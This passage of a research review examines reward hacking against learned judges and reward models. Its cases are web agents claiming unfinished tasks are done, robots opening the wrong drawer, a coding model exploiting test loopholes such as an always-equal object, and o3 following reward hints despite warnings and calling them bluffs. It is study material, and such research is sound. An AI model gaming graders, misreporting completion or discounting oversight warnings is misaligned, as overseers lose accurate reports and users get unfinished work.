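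Some of CUAJudge's 25 unconfirmed points may therefore be real successes that the rules missed. Agents trained on CUAJudge also did worse than the control on the test tasks, which is evidence of exploitation, but not with every starting model. With UI-TARS-1.5-7B, agents trained on CUAJudge scored 24.5% and those trained on the rules scored 22.9%.

*OSReward* (2026) found that judges of computer-use agents err mostly by accepting incomplete tasks, because they rely more on the agent's text history than on the screen. One likely exploit is therefore for an agent to raise its reward by describing unfinished work as finished.

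Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, closed off this route by showing their judge only the instruction and the final screenshot. Training on its verdicts raised checked success on OSWorld from 28.3% to 41.8%. They also tried correcting for the judge's known error rates. If it wrongly rejects a share $e_+$ of successes and wrongly accepts a share $e_-$ of failures, they replace its verdict $\tilde r$ (1 or 0) with

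$$\hat r=\frac{\tilde r-e_-}{1-e_+-e_-}.$$

For example, with $e_+=0.1$ and $e_-=0.2$, an accepted attempt earns 1.14 and a rejected one earns −0.29. Success on OSWorld rose slightly further, to 43.2%. The correction made more difference on a Windows benchmark, where success was 33.1% before training, 35.7% after training with raw verdicts and 44.2% after training with corrected ones.

The formula makes the reward correct on average, but a false success still earns as much as a real one. If the agent learns to produce false successes reliably, the correction won't prevent this. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that the error rates may change as the agent improves and reaches different screens.

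### Robots that open the wrong drawer

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, studied a robot arm that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. They trained it in simulation on the output of Robometer, a frozen vision-language reward model that evaluated eight frames from each attempt. They trained control agents on the simulator's record of task completion. Before training, the robot succeeded in 17.2% of attempts. In another 14.1%, it failed the task and opened the wrong drawer. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

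| Source of the reward | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, another reward model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Task completion (control) | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer with other drawers reset | +14.1 | +1.9 |

Counting each kind of failure exposed this exploitation, which an experimenter who waited for the true score to fall would have missed. Comparing success alone against the control gives only weak evidence of it, because the 3.7-point shortfall is barely distinguishable from chance.

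Robometer had also looked accurate before training. It scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but this fell to 54% when the failure was a wrong-drawer attempt. Such attempts made up only 17% of failures, so including them lowered the overall figure from about 91% to 85%.

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty explains why both outcomes increased. If the penalty has strength $\lambda$ and is strong enough to keep the policy close to its start, the frequency $p(c)$ of an outcome $c$ changes according to

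$$\frac{\partial\log p(c)}{\partial(1/\lambda)}=\mathbb{E}[\hat r\mid c]-\mathbb{E}[\hat r].$$

An outcome becomes more common if its average proxy reward is above the average for all attempts. Successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32. Training therefore replaced attempts that achieved little with both successes and wrong-drawer failures, even though Robometer scored the successes slightly higher.

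Luo and colleagues used this rule to predict which rewards the robot would exploit. Their predictions were correct in all nine of their studies, and they had made seven of them before training. To fix the problem, they returned the other drawers to their original positions in the simulator after each attempt, re-rendered the frames and gave those to Robometer. This removed the reward for moving the wrong drawer, and the agents then did about as well as the controls.

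The effect also appeared on a real robot without further training. The starting policy opened the wrong drawer and failed in 8.3% of 120 trials. This rate rose to 24.2% after training on Robometer in simulation, but only to 10.0% after training on task completion.

Other studies found similar errors in robot annotators. *Robometer* (2026) reported that the RoboReward model tends to give high rewards when the robot is doing the wrong task. *RoboReward* (2026) describes mistakes by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which gave full marks to a robot still holding a toy monkey above a towel, but only 2 out of 5 to one that had opened a drawer. *VLAW* (2026) reduced false successes by accepting an attempt only when the annotator's confidence was above 80%. In a nut-assembly task in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), the predicted reward rose during training, but the robot never succeeded.

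*SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether robots could learn from an annotator's rewards alone, starting from random movements. Robots succeeded at least half the time on seven of 40 tasks with GPT-5 as the annotator, on five with Gemini, and on 24 with SOLE-R1, a model trained for this purpose. In the failures with GPT-5 or Gemini, predicted progress was usually high while true success was low. In the failures with SOLE-R1, both were usually low, which suggests that its rewards were too weak to learn from.

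The annotator's training data mattered here, as it did for Tien and colleagues' robot arm. When Schroeder and colleagues left out realistic failed attempts and trained SOLE-R1 only on expert videos, some of which were partly reversed, exploitation increased substantially. The annotator scored attempts too highly when the gripper was only near the right object.

### Several rewards at once

Adding a second reward helps only if it catches failures that the first one misses. Yang and colleagues' web agents earned a positive reward only if their output had the correct format and the judge accepted the result. The format check prevents malformed commands, but it doesn't catch a failed attempt that is correctly formatted and that the judge wrongly accepts.

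Robometer's developers combine its progress estimate with a per-step penalty equal to the highest possible progress score, and end the episode when it detects success. Luo and colleagues found that this recipe increased wrong-drawer failures by 11.1 points, about as much as the simpler reward did. The success detector shares Robometer's error. In a related set of runs, it labeled 89% of wrong-drawer failures as successes, but only 73% of real successes.

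By contrast, a reward learned from demonstrations largely prevented hacking in Countdown-Code, a number puzzle whose test file the model can edit. Testing one annotator alone would overstate the danger in such a case, and could understate it if an extra reward introduced its own error. Experimenters should therefore also test the full combination a developer plans to use.

### What a model learns before it hacks

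Language models can learn about an evaluator before they visibly exploit it. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, June 2026) reports an experiment with Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, a model that writes code. The proxy reward came from an incomplete set of tests with three loopholes. One loophole was that the tests accepted an object programmed to count as equal to any answer. A complete set of tests supplied the true score, which the model never received.

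The proxy pass rate rose to 86%, while the true pass rate peaked at 49% around step 100 and then fell to 12%. During training, Beigi and colleagues repeatedly showed the model the same programs, some honest and some exploiting a loophole. They asked it whether each program solved the task, whether the tests would accept it, and which loophole it used, if any. Two other language models scored the answers.

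| What appeared | Training step |
|---|---|
| Judging whether a program is correct | 27 |
| Predicting what the tests accept | 47 |
| Explaining how to exploit the difference | 103 |
| Sustained hacking, in at least 25% of attempts | 164 |

The scores helped predict hacking. Among saved copies of the model that hacked in fewer than 5% of attempts, those with high scores hacked in 37% of attempts 20 steps later, compared with 5% for those with low scores.

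Beigi and colleagues also found patterns in the model's internal activity that corresponded to the three abilities. Suppressing those patterns lowered the hacking rate by 26 percentage points, while coding accuracy with no evaluator involved fell only from 61% to 59%. The suppression also increased ordinary failures, so they don't regard it as a clean remedy.

The questions may have prompted some of the reasoning they were meant to detect. The evaluator was also a program with known loopholes, whereas a learned annotator's errors may be harder for a model to represent. The experiment still shows that a low hacking rate at the end of a short test can be misleading.

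### When the evaluator changes

Many of the web and robot studies used a frozen annotator, so a frozen test is realistic for them. Where developers retrain the annotator, a frozen test may overstate how long an exploit would survive. Beigi and colleagues tested what happens to the agent when the evaluator improves. At step 180, when the agent was hacking in about 40% of attempts, they made several copies of it and continued training each with a different reward.

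Closing two of the three loopholes led the model to exploit the one that remained, which accounted for 85 to 91% of hacks. Replacing the proxy with the complete tests reduced the hacking rate to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the model could still explain the loopholes almost as well as before. When the original proxy was restored after 80 steps on the complete tests, sustained hacking returned within 22 steps, whereas it had taken 164 steps to appear the first time.

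Retraining an annotator could likewise make the agent stop using an exploit that no longer earned reward, but the agent might quickly return to it if a later annotator had a similar flaw. An experimenter can test for this by switching back to an earlier annotator and measuring how soon the agent exploits the same flaw again.

### Reasoning about the grader

An Atari agent has to find an exploit by chance before the reward can reinforce it. A language model may already have learned about automatic graders from text, or learned from earlier training what they tend to accept. It can use this to work out a likely flaw and try it deliberately.

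A model that reasons about the grader can try an exploit far more often than random exploration would. If random exploration produces the exploit once in 100,000 attempts and the model tries it once in 20, the chance that a group of eight attempts includes the exploit is about 0.008% for random exploration and $1-0.95^8\approx34\%$ for the model. The exploit's exposure, as Lyu and colleagues define it, is 5,000 times higher for the model, even though the annotator hasn't changed.

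*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* shows a model acting on information about reward without any such search. The prompt contains an instruction and a hint that an odd number will earn more reward, and the researchers counted how often the model followed the hint instead of the instruction. They tested the released version of OpenAI's o3 and two copies, one early and one late, from the part of training meant to improve its capabilities. The late copy followed the hint most often.

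The model followed the hint when the prompt called the quantity a reward, score or grade, but not when the prompt called it a cost or loss. It also decoded a hint written in Brainfuck, a programming language known for being hard to read. The model still sometimes followed the hint when the prompt said that doing so would be misaligned, and when the prompt warned that people would read its reasoning. In some cases, it reasoned that the warning was probably a bluff.

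Commenters disagreed about the model's goal. One view is that such an obvious hack suggests that the model seeks reward only in the current episode, since a model with a hidden long-term goal would avoid giving itself away. The reply is that such a model might expect no serious consequences from being caught, so the behaviour doesn't show which kind of goal the model has.

The more important limitation for testing an annotator is that the prompt states what earns reward, whereas an agent gets no such hint about a learned annotator's errors. The toy environment is therefore evidence that a model will use such information, but not that it could discover the errors by itself. To measure how much the information helps, an experimenter could describe the annotator's training to one group of agents but not another, and compare how soon each group starts to exploit the annotator.

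### Learned models of the environment

An agent can also exploit errors in a learned model of how its environment behaves. Suppose the crate robot trains in a learned simulator that wrongly predicts that a thrown crate will land neatly on the shelf. Even with a perfect reward, the robot may learn to throw crates, scoring 10 in the simulator and 0 in the warehouse. *DynaWeb* (2026) trains web agents in a learned simulator.

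*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), from May 2026, defines the problem by analogy with Skalse and colleagues' definition of hackability. Let $T$ be the true dynamics and $\hat T$ the learned ones. The learned model is exploitable if there are two policies such that

$$J_T(\pi)>J_T(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\hat T}(\pi)<J_{\hat T}(\pi').$$

The reward is the same in both comparisons, but the predicted consequences of the agent's actions differ. As with rewards, exploitability is practically unavoidable when the agent can choose any policy. For a finite set of policies, a useful unhackable proxy reward always exists under mild conditions, but there is no such guarantee for a learned model of the dynamics.

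The paper also gives a limit on how far ahead an agent can plan safely. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and $\delta$ is the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states. If disagreements of up to $\varepsilon$ in total return are acceptable, the effective planning horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ can be at most

$$H=\frac{1+\varepsilon+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

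With $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=1\%$, the horizon is $(2+20)/2=11$ steps. Reducing the error to 0.01% extends it only to 101 steps, so planning about ten times as far ahead requires a model with a hundredth of the error.

If both the dynamics and the reward are learned, a drop in the true score could come from errors in either. To find the source, the experimenter can run the trained policy in the real environment and score those trajectories with both the learned and the true reward. If the learned reward scores them too highly, it is a source of error. If it scores them accurately but the learned dynamics model predicted much better trajectories, the error is in the dynamics model. Both errors can occur in the same run.

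### The case for and against small tests

The main argument for small tests is that they can isolate a cause. Wan and colleagues had to compare two fallible sources, the judge and the rules, but Luo and colleagues could change the reward alone in their simulator and count every drawer that moved. As a control, they also re-rendered the final frames without resetting the other objects. The wrong-object failures still increased, which showed that the reset, not the re-rendering, had fixed the problem. Such a control would be difficult in a large commercial training run.

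The flaws in small tests may be too simple to represent those in real training. A planted bonus for the phrase "feel free" is easy to find and count, while a judge that relies on an agent's account of a long task may make many related errors. Programmed labels also leave out the systematic mistakes that people make. However, some flaws in real annotators' judgments are also simple, and an agent can open the wrong drawer without a subtle strategy.

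The agents tested may also be too weak to find exploits that stronger agents would find. Atari agents can't read about graders, and even a 14-billion-parameter coding model is far less capable than the best current systems. This mostly weakens results that show no exploitation, since a stronger agent can probably find any exploit that a weak one finds.

The hardest objection to answer is that effect sizes change with the details of the setup. In a second task, Luo and colleagues' robot had to stack a red cube on a block while ignoring a similar cube. Training on Robometer raised the rate of wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69%. With the two cubes' positions swapped, the same training reduced the rate from 18% to zero. The damage in the access-control experiments also shrank when the researchers rebuilt them in different software. A developer therefore can't apply a figure such as "11 points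 more failures" from one experiment to another system.

The direction of an effect is more likely to carry over if the experiment has identified its cause. The drawer results, for example, appeared again on the real robot. To find the size of the effect, developers have to test their own annotator with their own starting policy. Part of this testing can be done before training. Luo and colleagues' check at that stage needed between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a single training run, which is few enough for a person to label the videos from a real robot by hand.
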